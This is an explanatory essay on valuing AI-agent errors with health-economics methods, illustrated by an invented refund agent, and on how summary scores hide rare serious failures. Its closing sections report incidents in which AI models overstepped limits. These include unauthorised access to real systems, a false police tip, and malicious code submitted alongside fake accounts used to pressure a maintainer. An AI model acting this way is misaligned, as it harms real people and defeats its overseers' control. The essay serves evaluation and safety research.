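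Zellinger and Thomson object to the reasoning behind cost-of-pass because retrying doesn't help with a question that an agent always gets wrong. This is a fair criticism of *Efficient Agents*, which divides average cost by average accuracy. It applies less to Erol and colleagues, who estimate a success rate for each question and treat the cost as infinite when a model never succeeds.

Pricing errors is closely related to net benefit. With a $10 threshold, the shop can treat each unit of value that an agent falls short of a full completion as a $10 loss. Before follow-up, with wrong payments at 0, the total cost per case is:

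P: $0.50 + $10 × (1 − 0.760) = $2.90

Q: $1.20 + $10 × (1 − 0.848) = $2.72

Q is cheaper by $0.18, which is also its extra net benefit. The two methods always rank options the same way if they use the same outcome values.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than running the model. They put the error price at which reasoning models become worthwhile at one cent, though in one place they give it as $0.20. Both figures are small compared with the cost of most mistakes at work. They also tested cascades, in which a cheaper model answers first and passes the question to a stronger one if its answer is uncertain. The stronger model alone usually did better once an error cost more than $0.10, but one cascade beat it for most error prices up to $10,000 because its first model was unusually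 good at detecting its own mistakes.

The advice is reasonable when the more powerful model makes far fewer errors, but less helpful when the agents perform similarly. After follow-up, each lost full completion costs the shop far more than running either agent, but Q prevents too few of these losses to justify the extra $0.70.

### Economic evaluations of medical AI

Medical researchers have already used these methods to evaluate AI, and their results suggest what could go wrong with agents. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 evaluations of AI tools that tailor care to individual patients, mostly by reading medical images or predicting risk. Of the 46 main ICER results, 41 (89%) were favorable: 26 showed that the AI saved money, and another 15 showed that it was cost-effective. The median health gain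 was small, at 0.006 QALYs per patient, or about two days in full health, and the median saving was $26 per patient.

The choice of comparator probably made many of the tools look better. Net benefit was $665 lower (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157) in estimates that compared AI with the best alternative than in those that used standard care or nothing, after adjusting for other differences. The median net benefit was only $212, so a difference of this size could easily change a decision. Of the 40 evaluations that used models to project costs and benefits, 35% did not use the best alternative as the comparator and 45% left out relevant costs.

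Zhang and colleagues also raise concerns about studies funded by for-profit companies, which had a net benefit $248 higher. That is weak evidence of bias, because the 95% confidence interval ran from $972 lower to $1,469 higher. The lack of information about how people used the tools is more troubling. Only 6 of 50 datasets accounted for whether people followed the AI's advice, though even excellent advice may produce no benefit if doctors ignore it. None of the 48 evaluations discussed users' safety concerns or how to monitor them.

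A second review, by Teali, Kolasa and colleagues, in *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, was similarly favourable. Of 30 studies that reported ICERs, 27 found AI cost-effective in at least one scenario, and 18 found that it cost less and worked at least as well. Requiring only one favourable scenario is a low standard, since researchers can usually find assumptions that help a product. None of the 34 studies in the review modelled how the AI might change through learning, or reported differences between the patients in its training data and those it would serve. A shop's evidence has similar gaps if it tests an agent on last year's refund cases and then changes the model or starts selling to a different group of customers.

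## Testing whether the decision survives uncertainty

The shop has calculated every net benefit so far from single best estimates, such as Q's 70% rate of full resolutions. Those estimates come from 400 runs of each agent, and another 400 would have given slightly different ones. Before paying for Q, the shop needs to know how likely better information would be to reverse its choice, and how much a wrong choice would cost.

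Health economists use probabilistic sensitivity analysis to test whether a decision survives uncertainty. They recompute the decision many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from probability distributions. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* (Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2005) explains why NICE already required this analysis for every cost-effectiveness model submitted to it.

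### The calculation step by step

1. List every uncertain input: the share of runs in each outcome state, the costs and the value weights.
2. Give each input a distribution that suits the kind of quantity it is and the evidence for it.
3. Link the inputs that rise and fall together.
4. Draw one value for each input and calculate each agent's net benefit.
5. Repeat this thousands of times.
6. Report each agent's average net benefit, how widely it varies, and how often each agent comes out best.

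| Input | Distribution | Why it suits the input |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of runs in all the outcome states | Dirichlet | The shares are never negative and always add up to 1 |
| A single share, such as cases reopened | Beta | It stays between 0 and 1 |
| Average cost per case | Gamma | It is never negative but can be far above the estimate |
| A disputed value weight | A range, such as 0.2 to 0.6 for state C | No measurement favours one point in the range |

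To draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a program generates a gamma-distributed random number for each state, with the shape parameter equal to the number of runs in that state. It then divides each number by the sum of all the numbers. Q's share of full resolutions averages 70% across the draws, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. With 4,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points. A state with no runs gets a share of zero in every draw, so the shop needs an assumption about events it has never seen, such as wrong payments by P.

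For a cost with mean m and standard deviation s, the gamma distribution has shape (m/s)² and scale s²/m. If Q's cost of $1.20 has a standard deviation of $0.12, the shape is 100 and the scale is 0.012.

NICE's current manual tells analysts to justify each distribution with evidence. If there is too little data, they can use formal methods to collect experts' estimates. If two distributions are equally plausible, they should run the analysis with each.

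Correlations between inputs matter because the shop cares about the difference between the agents. Both agents' costs include an employee's time, so a pay rise makes both more expensive. If each cost has a standard deviation of 10% and the two always move together, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $0.07. Sampling the costs independently would give $0.13, which overstates the uncertainty.

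A disputed value needs more care than an uncertain cost. Customers value a wrong payment (state E) at −5, and managers value it at −20. The shop should run the whole analysis separately for each value, because drawing values from the range between them would hide the disagreement, just as averaging does.

In the invented example, suppose that the costs move together as above, the value of a partly done case lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and P never pays the wrong person. Before any cases reopen, and with the threshold at $10, the results are approximately:

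| Value weight of E | Q's average extra net benefit per case | Draws in which Q is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.18 | 77% |
| −20 | −$0.82 | 9% |

NICE suggests deciding how many draws are enough by checking how the results vary as the number grows. With 10,000 draws, the 77% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. More draws reduce only the simulation noise, so the shop has to run more cases to become more certain about the agents.

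### Changing one input at a time

A simpler approach is to change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. This shows which inputs matter most and the value at which the decision flips, which NICE calls a switching value. With E at −20, each wrong payment costs $200, so Q's extra net benefit per case is $0.18 minus $200 times its rate of wrong payments. The switching value for that rate is 0.09%, or about one case in 1,100. Q's observed rate of 0.5% is more than five times as high.

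However, several inputs can be wrong at once. With E at 0, Q's lead of $0.18 falls to $0.06 if Q costs 10% more than expected, and to $0.08 if its results are worth 0.01 full completions less per case. The shop would still choose Q after either change alone, but both together would put Q $0.04 behind P. NICE warns that one-at-a-time tests become less helpful as the number of inputs grows, because they can't represent the inputs' combined effect.

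Calculations that use average inputs can also mislead when a small change in an input has a sudden effect. Suppose Q's rate of wrong payments is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%, and the shop's payment company closes the account of any customer above 0.6%. At the average rate of 0.5%, the account looks safe, but there is a 50% chance of losing it. Repeating the calculation with many randomly drawn rates reveals that risk.

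### Chance, uncertain rates and doubt about the model

*Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012) separates several kinds of uncertainty. Its guidance comes from a task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making.

Results vary by chance even when the underlying rate is known. If Q paid the wrong person in exactly 0.5% of cases, a shop with 200 cases a month would have no wrong payments in 37% of months and two or more in 26%. Further testing cannot remove this variation. It matters for planning cash reserves, but it mostly averages out over many cases. The distributions in a probabilistic sensitivity analysis should therefore describe uncertainty about the average cost of a case, not the much wider spread of costs between individual cases.

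The method handles uncertainty about rates and averages well. The shop doesn't know whether Q's true rate of full resolutions is 68% or 72%, and the Dirichlet distribution gives a reasonable description of that uncertainty based on the 400 runs.

The method is much less useful for uncertainty about the model itself. If the test cases leave out foreign customers, or the list of outcome states leaves out wrong payments, all 10,000 draws will leave them out too. Such omissions can matter a lot. With E at 0, counting the reopened refund cases lowers the share of draws in which Q is better from 77% to about 41%. More draws from the original grades could not have revealed this change.

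*Decision-analytical models as causal models* (Korf, Hunink and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors in medical models into model bias and target bias. Model bias comes from the model's structure and would remain even if every input were correct. For example, an analyst who combines two studies may wrongly assume that two of the outcomes the studies measured were unrelated. Target bias comes from inputs that measure the wrong thing, such as a treatment effect estimated in patients unlike those the decision concerns. More data of the same kind would narrow the distributions around the wrong answer.

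NICE asks analysts to document their structural assumptions and repeat the analysis under a representative range of plausible alternatives. Analysts can also assign each alternative a probability and include it in the draws, but they must explain where the probabilities came from. Deliberately implausible scenarios are useful only for showing that an uncertainty doesn't change the decision. For example, if Q lost even with its checking time set to zero, the shop could stop measuring checking time. NICE also asks for an overall assessment that covers uncertainties missing from the calculation and those that further evidence is unlikely to reduce.

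### The acceptability curve

An acceptability curve shows how the share of draws in which an option is better changes with the threshold. Ben van Hout and colleagues introduced it in 1994. As OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* explains, they first plotted simulated pairs of extra cost and extra effect on the cost-effectiveness plane, then calculated the share of pairs that would be acceptable at each price for a unit of health.

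Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, show that many acceptability curves do not rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as textbook curves do. At a threshold of zero, the curve gives the probability that the new option saves money. At very high thresholds, it approaches the probability that the new option produces more value. The curve can fall as well as rise, because a higher threshold makes it harder to justify an option that saves money but does worse work. They also point out that "the probability that it is cost-effective" is a Bayesian statement, meaning it treats the unknown rates as having probabilities.

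For the refund agents, using the same assumptions as before, the curve and the average gain are roughly:

| Threshold | Q better, E at 0 | Q's average gain, E at 0 | Q better, E at −20 | Q's average gain, E at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3% | −$0.26 | under 1% | −$0.76 |
| $10 | 77% | $0.18 | 9% | −$0.82 |
| $20 | 99% | $1.06 | 29% | −$0.94 |
| $100 | over 99% | $8.10 | 47% | −$1.90 |

With E at −20, Q's curve climbs from under 1% to 47% as the threshold rises, but its average loss also grows, from $0.76 to $1.90. Both increase because the uncertainty about wrong payments is skewed, with Q's rate of wrong payments below 0.5% in most draws and far above that in a few. A higher threshold makes the small difference in running costs less important, so Q wins more of the ordinary draws, but it also makes each wrong payment more expensive.

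Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007), in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, object that the curve can be the same for very different situations. If a new option already costs more and does worse in some draws, making it far worse in those draws leaves the curve unchanged. They prefer to report an interval for the net benefit, which shows how large the gain or loss might be. Briggs and colleagues would keep the curve but publish it with the value of perfect information, which measures how much the decision-maker stands to lose because of the uncertainty. Both proposals account for the size of a possible mistake as well as its probability.

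### Choosing by expected net benefit

In *Representing uncertainty*, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001) proposed a cost-effectiveness frontier to connect the curve to the decision. At each threshold, the frontier shows only the option with the highest expected (average) net benefit and the probability that this option is cost-effective. When E is −20, P has the highest expected net benefit at every threshold in the table. NICE now asks for this frontier whenever analysts present acceptability curves.

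The frontier follows the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit, whatever the probability that another option is better. Claxton (1999) argued for this rule in *The irrelevance of inference*, against the habit of waiting for statistical significance. A buyer who waits still has to use one of the options, and keeping the old one might be the wrong choice. With E at 0 and day-one grades, the evidence for Q is far from the usual 95% standard, but the shop would give up an average of $0.18 a case by staying with P. On this view, the buyer should use the best current estimate to choose an option today and consider uncertainty when deciding whether to collect more evidence.

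The rule can also favour the option that is probably worse. Suppose, in the invented example, that Q's developers trace its two wrong payments to a fault and say they have fixed it. The shop thinks there is an 80% chance the fix works completely and a 20% chance it does nothing. The shop uses the grades from before any cases reopened and values a wrong payment at −20.

| | Probability | Q's extra net benefit per case |
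|---|---|---|
| The fix works and Q makes no wrong payments | 80% | $0.18 |
| The fix fails and Q makes them in 0.5% of cases | 20% | −$0.82 |

Q is therefore "80% likely to be cost-effective". Its expected extra net benefit is:

0.80 × $0.18 − 0.20 × $0.82 = −$0.02

The shop should choose P, even though it is 80% likely to be the worse agent, because Q's possible loss is more than four times its possible gain. Q has the higher expected net benefit only if the chance of a failed fix is below 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.82), or 18%.

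The 80% would stay the same even if the possible loss were much larger. If a failed fix meant wrong payments in 5% of cases, Q would lose $9.82 a case in that scenario and $1.82 on average. A manager who saw only the probability could not tell these two situations apart.

### When a buyer cannot spread or undo a loss

Following the average is easiest to justify for an organisation that makes many separate decisions. A national health service funds hundreds of treatments, so those that do better than expected offset those that do worse, and millions of taxpayers share any remaining loss. But a small shop may choose its refund agent only once and bear any loss alone.

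Suppose the chance of a failed fix is only 10%, the shop handles 10,000 cases a year, and the $200 for each wrong payment is a real cash loss. Q's expected gain is then $800 a year. But Q also has a 10% chance of losing $8,200, which a shop with $5,000 in the bank might not survive. The shop can sensibly refuse Q even though its expected gain is positive.

Defenders of expected net benefit can reply that the shop should have counted bankruptcy as a further harm when it valued the outcome. That reply is fair if the shop can put a number on the harm. A buyer who can't may prefer a firm limit on the possible loss.

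Spreading losses also requires the losses to be largely independent. If a thousand shops use the same version of Q and the fix has failed, they all lose money in the same month. An insurer covering them would face one very large loss instead of many small ones that average out.

Whether the shop can reverse its choice matters even more in this example. Go back to the 20% chance of a failed fix, where signing up for a full year of Q loses an average of $200. Now suppose that the shop learns of each wrong payment immediately and can return to P at no cost. If the fix has failed, the first wrong payment arrives after 200 cases on average, by which time the shop has lost about $164 in net benefit. If the fix has worked, the shop gains $1,800 over the year. The expected gain is:

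0.80 × $1,800 − 0.20 × $164 ≈ $1,407

Even if the shop doesn't learn of the wrong payment for a month, the expected gain is still about $1,270. So a trial that the shop can stop is a good choice here, while a fixed contract is a bad one. This reasoning holds only when the business can recover from the first failure, so it doesn't justify a live trial of an agent whose first serious failure could delete the only copy of a company's records.

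### What further testing is worth

A shop can also test Q before letting it handle real money. The expected value of perfect information is the most that any amount of testing could be worth:

value of perfect information = average of the best net benefit in each scenario − best average net benefit

If the shop knew for certain whether the fix had worked, it would use Q in the 80% of scenarios where Q is better, gaining $0.18 a case over P, and use P in the rest. Its average gain would be 0.80 × $0.18 = $0.144 a case. Without that knowledge, its best choice is P, which gains nothing extra. A test is therefore worth at most $0.144 a case, or $1,440 over 10,000 cases.

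A real test is imperfect, because an agent with the fault might get through it without a wrong payment. Suppose each test run costs $1.20, harms nobody, and leads the shop to reject Q if a single wrong payment occurs. For a year of 10,000 cases:

| Test runs | Chance that a faulty Q passes | Value of the test | Cost of the test | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | $447 | $120 | $327 |
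| 400 | 13% | $1,219 | $480 | $739 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | $1,429 | $1,200 | $229 |

The best test size is close to 400 runs. A test of 25 runs or fewer would be worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave P with the higher expected net benefit. The best size also depends on how long the shop will use the results. If the developers replace Q's model after three months, the shop would use the results for only 2,500 decisions, and 400 runs would cost $480 to gain about $305.

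The probability of a wrong choice is a poor guide to the value of testing. In the earlier analysis with E at 0, the shop would choose Q with a 23% chance of being wrong, but perfect information would be worth only about $0.03 a case because a wrong choice would usually lose little money. Repeating the calculation for individual inputs can show which to measure next. With E at −20, the shop should spend its testing budget on measuring the rate of wrong payments rather than refining the rate of small defects.

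### Deciding by the probability of profit

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a decision similar to the shop's. Its model estimates whether an organisation would profit from giving its staff a large language model. The paper applies it to security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible cyberattacks.

When an analyst uses the language model, a correct answer reduces the time for a task to a fraction η of what it would otherwise take. A wrong answer means that the analyst has to do the whole task again, with a further penalty β for the time already lost. If the language model is correct with probability E (here an accuracy, not an outcome state), the average time relative to working without it is:

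E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

Casoria and colleagues set both η and β to 0.75 in their cautious scenario. Their most accurate language model is right 92% of the time, so the formula gives 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 1.75 = 0.83, a saving of 17%. At 58% accuracy, the result is 1.17, so the analysts would be slower than before. The break-even accuracy is 75%, before charges for the language model or setup costs.

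They draw accuracy and speed from beta distributions, and the number of alerts, the effort per task and several other quantities from gamma distributions. For each configuration, they make 10,000 draws and calculate the probability of a positive return, treating 80% or more as high confidence. They spread setup costs over three years and express them as a share of the original staff cost.

In the cautious scenario, only accurate models bought through a cloud service reach 80%, and only if setup costs are below 10% and the inputs are known to within about 5%. No model reaches 80% once the standard deviations are 25% of the averages. If analysts spent no time on the alerts the language model handled correctly, the best models would still reach 80% with setup costs of 80% to 90%. Casoria and colleagues conclude that automation is the main way to make adoption profitable and that the cost of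 errors is secondary.

That conclusion about errors depends on the model leaving out any error that lets an attacker in, which would be the equivalent of the refund agents' wrong payment. In the main simulations, analysts notice every wrong answer and redo the task, so an error can only waste time. Critical alerts are also excluded because a separate team handles them.

Casoria and colleagues do provide a separate calculation for such errors. They put the cost of a breach at $10.22 million and find that, with full automation and their most accurate model, one extra breach every seven years or so would cancel the whole profit. They advise centres to automate fully only if they expect fewer breaches than that. The figures imply a profit of about $1.4 million a year when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that full automation adds a 20% chance of one such breach each year. The centre would then make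 a profit in 80% of years and lose about $0.6 million a year on average:

$1.4 million − 0.20 × $10.22 million ≈ −$0.6 million

A rule that requires an 80% probability of profit would approve this. Casoria and colleagues also report the loss that a centre has a 10% chance of reaching or exceeding, which gives some information about the size of possible losses. That figure does not account for undetected breaches, because the simulations behind it contain none, and it does not show how far losses in the worst tenth of results could exceed it.

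The probabilities also depend on assumptions that a buyer may not share. Casoria and colleagues give every uncertain input the same relative spread, arguing that different spreads would suggest a precision they don't have, and repeat the analysis at 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. This is a clear way to explore the problem, but an 80% probability at the 5% level means little to a centre that has never measured how long its analysts take. The spread also combines limited knowledge with day-to-day variation, and better measurement reduces only the first. They also draw the language model's effect on speed separately for each task, role and level of severity, so errors cancel out in the simulation in a way they would not if analysts were slower than expected at everything.

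The accuracy figures come mostly from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and many of the tested models are now obsolete. Casoria and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to release their code so that organisations can enter their own figures. If a centre does so, the draws should include a rate and a cost for undetected errors, and the centre should rank its options by average return before looking at the probability of profit.

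## How summary scores hide rare serious failures

Agent Q paid the wrong person in two of its 400 runs. Whether those two runs affect the shop's choice depends on which results the shop collects, how it scores them, and how it combines the scores. A summary score can hide rare serious failures in at least six ways, and each leaves signs that a reader can look for in the published score.

### Scales that stop at zero

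If the lowest possible score is 0, a run that does serious harm can score the same as one that achieves nothing useful. With wrong payments (state E) valued at 0, Q averages 0.848. Q had two runs that ended in wrong payments and 28 that achieved nothing useful (state D). If all 30 had ended in wrong payments, its average would still be 0.848. If those 30 wrong payments were each valued at −20, the average would be (339.2 − 600) / 400 = −0.652. The shop's choice changes when a wrong payment is valued at −17.6, which is not possible on a scale with a minimum of 0.

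On the programming benchmark ExpertCrowd-SWE, a useless change and one that fails a gate both score 0. In the results of Vrdoljak and colleagues, 14 of the 699 combinations of model and task scored 0 on all five runs. Two of the 14 come from the job-queue task, their clearest case of gates affecting scores, but the scores alone do not show whether a run failed a gate or made no useful progress.

To check for this problem, a reader can work out what an agent would score for doing nothing. If no run can score lower than that, the scale cannot show when an agent has made things worse.

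### Good results that offset a disaster

An average lets ordinary successes make up for a disaster, even when the scale includes negative values. Suppose Q's developers make it bolder. Of the 28 cases where it did nothing useful, it now resolves 27 fully and pays the wrong person in the other. With wrong payments at −20, its average is:

(299.2 + 27 − 20) / 400 = 0.766

Before the change, Q's average was 0.748, below P's 0.760. Q's average is now higher than P's, even though its wrong payments have increased from two to three.

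This is the right result if the manager would accept one more wrong payment in return for 27 more resolved cases. But the arithmetic is the same if the −20 was a guess, or if the shop gets the benefit and its customers bear the loss. The warning sign is a headline score that can rise along with the number of serious failures, reported without a separate count of those failures.

### The debate over composite endpoints

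Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. A composite endpoint counts a patient as having a bad outcome if any of several events occurs, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital stay. Milder events are usually more common, so they can determine the result.

The DREAM trial, published in 2006, tested whether the drug rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes in 5,269 people at high risk of it. The main outcome was diabetes or death, which occurred in 11.6% of people on the drug and 26.0% of those on placebo. Almost all the difference came from diabetes diagnoses. Thirty people died in the drug group and 33 in the placebo group, too few to show whether the drug affected the risk of dying. Heart failure, which the main outcome did not include, occurred in 14 people on the drug and two on placebo.

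Defenders of composites reply that trials need them for adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of all bad events. If 1% of untreated patients die, a trial needs nearly 22,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on deaths. If 10% of untreated patients have some event in the composite, about 2,000 per group are enough. Including death also keeps a drug that kills people from appearing to prevent diabetes, because patients who die early can't go on to develop it.

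Combining events increases statistical power when the treatment affects every event in roughly the same way. When it doesn't, the extra events mostly make the estimate of the treatment's effect on mild events more precise. Researchers can reduce this problem by combining only events of similar importance and reporting the results for each event.

The refund agents show how a composite score can hide serious failures. Suppose the shop counts a run as an "error" if it has either a small defect (state B) or a wrong payment. P has 60 small defects and no wrong payments, while Q has 58 small defects and two wrong payments, so both have an error rate of exactly 15%.

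### Rankings that ignore distance

Ranking methods record which of two runs is better but not by how much. The probability that a random run by Q beats a random run by P, with ties counted as half, is 0.5584. If Q's two wrong payments had been harmless runs in state D, each would have tied with P's 60 runs in that state instead of losing to them. That would turn 120 losses into ties, adding 60 to Q's score across 160,000 pairs and raising the probability only to 0.5588.

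The change would be equally small whether a wrong payment cost the shop $20 or $20 million. Even if all 30 of Q's runs in states D and E had been wrong payments, Q would still come out ahead, with a probability of 0.553.

The win ratio compares runs on the most serious event first, which helps when serious events are common but gives little protection when they are rare. If the shop compared every pair of runs on wrong payments first, those payments would decide only 800 of the 160,000 pairs, or 0.5%.

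A reader can test whether a method accounts for the severity of failures by imagining that the worst outcome became ten times worse. If the published result would stay the same, the method uses only the order of the outcomes. Pass rates and medians have the same weakness.

### Severity weights with a cap

Rabanser and colleagues use severity weights in their safety score, which combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

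safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An AI judge rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts. Two very different agents can then have the same safety score:

| Result of 100 tasks | Tasks without a violation | Average severity | Safety score |
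|---|---|---|---|
| One high-severity violation | 99% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Four low-severity violations | 96% | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Under these weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four minor ones, but by the shop's own values, one wrong payment does as much damage as 105 small defects. If a full resolution is worth 1, a small defect lowers that value by 0.2, while a wrong payment, valued at −20, lowers it by 21.

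The cap also removes differences among the worst violations. An agent that exposes one customer's address and an agent that exposes every customer's address would both get a weight of 1 if the judge rated both as high. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, a test of how agents respond to risk, identify six features that affect how dangerous an action is:

- how harmful its direct result is
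- how many people or systems it touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it afterwards

Three levels of severity cannot capture much of this variation. A quick check is to divide the highest weight by the lowest, then ask whether the people affected would accept that many minor failures in place of one major failure. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, so readers can distinguish the two agents in the table, which they could not do from the 0.99 alone.

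### Failures that never enter the data

Some failures are missing from the data before anyone calculates a score, sometimes because evaluators discarded the runs. Suppose Q's two wrong payments happened in runs that also reached a time limit, and the shop removed those runs as invalid. With wrong payments valued at −20, this would raise Q's average from 0.748 to 339.2 / 398 = 0.852, well above P's 0.760.

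Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced 84 runs that had reached a step or output limit, slightly more than the 80 runs that scored zero because of a failed gate. Any gate failures among the replaced runs would be missing from the published results. Shang and colleagues leave cases out of their headline results when their AI judges cannot reach a majority. Such rules can be reasonable, but the cases they remove may be unusually bad. Readers should compare the number of runs started with the number scored, and be wary if only one is available.

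Harm can also occur where the grader doesn't check. If a refund grader checks only the payment ledger, the order record and the message to the customer, it will give full marks to an agent that issues the refund correctly but also sends the customer's address to a stranger. Q's average would be 0.848 whether this happened in none of its runs or in 100 of them. If a grader's description mentions only the intended result, there is reason to suspect that it misses harm of this kind.

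Evaluators may also find the harm only after they have published the score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. In August, staff found a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case, from January.

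Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, although Claude would not have reviewed a harmful run that the initial scan missed. Anyone who claims that an agent caused no serious harm should describe how the search for harm was done, which runs it covered and when it ended.

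### Outcomes that nobody listed

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis covers only the outcomes its designers included. Suppose the shop had forgotten to list wrong payments as a state, and the grader put Q's two wrong payments under "nothing useful". Before any cases reopen, Q would then be better in 77% of the draws, compared with 9% when wrong payments are listed and valued at −20. Even with a complete list, the percentage doesn't reflect the size of the possible loss, so Q could be 80% likely to be better and still have the lower expected net benefit.

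The missing outcome can matter even if it is rare. If one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per case of causing an unlisted harm valued at −20, and the other has no such risk, the expected cost is 0.001 × 20 × $10 = $0.20 a case, which is more than Q's $0.18 lead when wrong payments count as 0.

Untested conditions cause the same problem. When Shang and colleagues changed their scenarios so that nobody could stop an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that models had originally handled safely became unsafe. If the shop tests its agents with an employee approving each payment and later removes that step, the draws will have come from conditions that no longer exist.

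The simplest sign that grading may miss unexpected harms is a list of outcomes with no entry for "other harm". Adding one gives graders somewhere to record such a harm, though it doesn't show how likely one is. It also helps if people read some complete runs without a checklist, since a checklist directs their attention to failures somebody has already thought of.

### Two incidents from 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. In it, the model claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the website contained no description of the killer.

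This run could have received full marks for task completion, because the model chose a form, filled it in and submitted it. A checklist of forbidden actions might also have missed the false tip to the police. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. A grader would have caught the tip only by counting it as a destructive submission.

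A 30-day follow-up would have ended before Anthropic discovered the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

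Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other cases and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That description is fair, but a score based only on actual damage would give the agent credit because a spam filter stopped its message. If the message had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

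The other incident happened in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

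A score that recorded only whether the agent retrieved the flag would have missed this attack. AISI discovered it when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs by several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of them, or 8%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. An average over all the models would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was in this test. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do this in normal use, where safeguards are on.

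Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so asking it about its limits would not have been a reliable substitute for watching what it did. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned in this way. Discarding such runs would remove some of the most informative failures.

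### What separate safety scores and gates can do

Some evaluators already protect against offsetting. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because serious violations are rare, and an average could hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases if the agent behaves safely in the other 99%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they also left safety out because they were still refining how to measure it.

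Suppose an agent scores 0.99 on safety and 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions. Adding safety as a fourth, equally weighted dimension would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. If the agent then became much more dangerous and its safety score fell to 0.89, its overall score would still be 0.82, higher than the 0.80 it would get with safety left out. Keeping safety separate avoids this, though the safety score still has its own cap on severity.

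Gates stop good work from offsetting a serious failure within the same run, but they have little effect on an average over many runs. Under the refund checklist, a gate lowers the score of each of Q's two wrong-payment runs by at most 0.65. Over 400 runs, that is at most 1.3 points in total, or about 0.003 off the average.

The ExpertCrowd-SWE results show the same effect. Failed gates set the scores of 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 500 runs to zero, and those runs lost 0.43 each on average. This lowered the model's benchmark score by 11 × 0.43 / 500, or less than one percentage point. Blockers caused most of the 3.7 points that the model lost to blockers and gates together, because they affected many more runs.

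An evaluator who considers a failure serious enough for a gate should report the number of runs that fail that gate next to the average score. The buyer can then set a limit on how often the agent fails it across all runs. For example, a shop might refuse any agent that pays the wrong person in more than one in 1,000 cases, however good its average is. Checking whether an agent meets such a limit can take thousands of runs.

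### Harm that an agent prevents

Focusing on the worst case can cause harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that the shop's only alternative to Q is to have employees handle every refund, and that employees pay the wrong person in 1% of cases while Q does so in 0.5%. A rule that excluded any agent with a wrong payment on its record would exclude Q and raise the number of wrong payments from 50 to 100 per 10,000 refunds.

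A rule based on the single worst run also rewards developers for testing less. An agent that pays the wrong person in 0.5% of cases will probably avoid that mistake in 100 test runs but will almost certainly make it at least once in 1,000. More thorough testing therefore makes the agent more likely to be rejected. Almost any useful agent or human employee would eventually do something bad in a large enough test.

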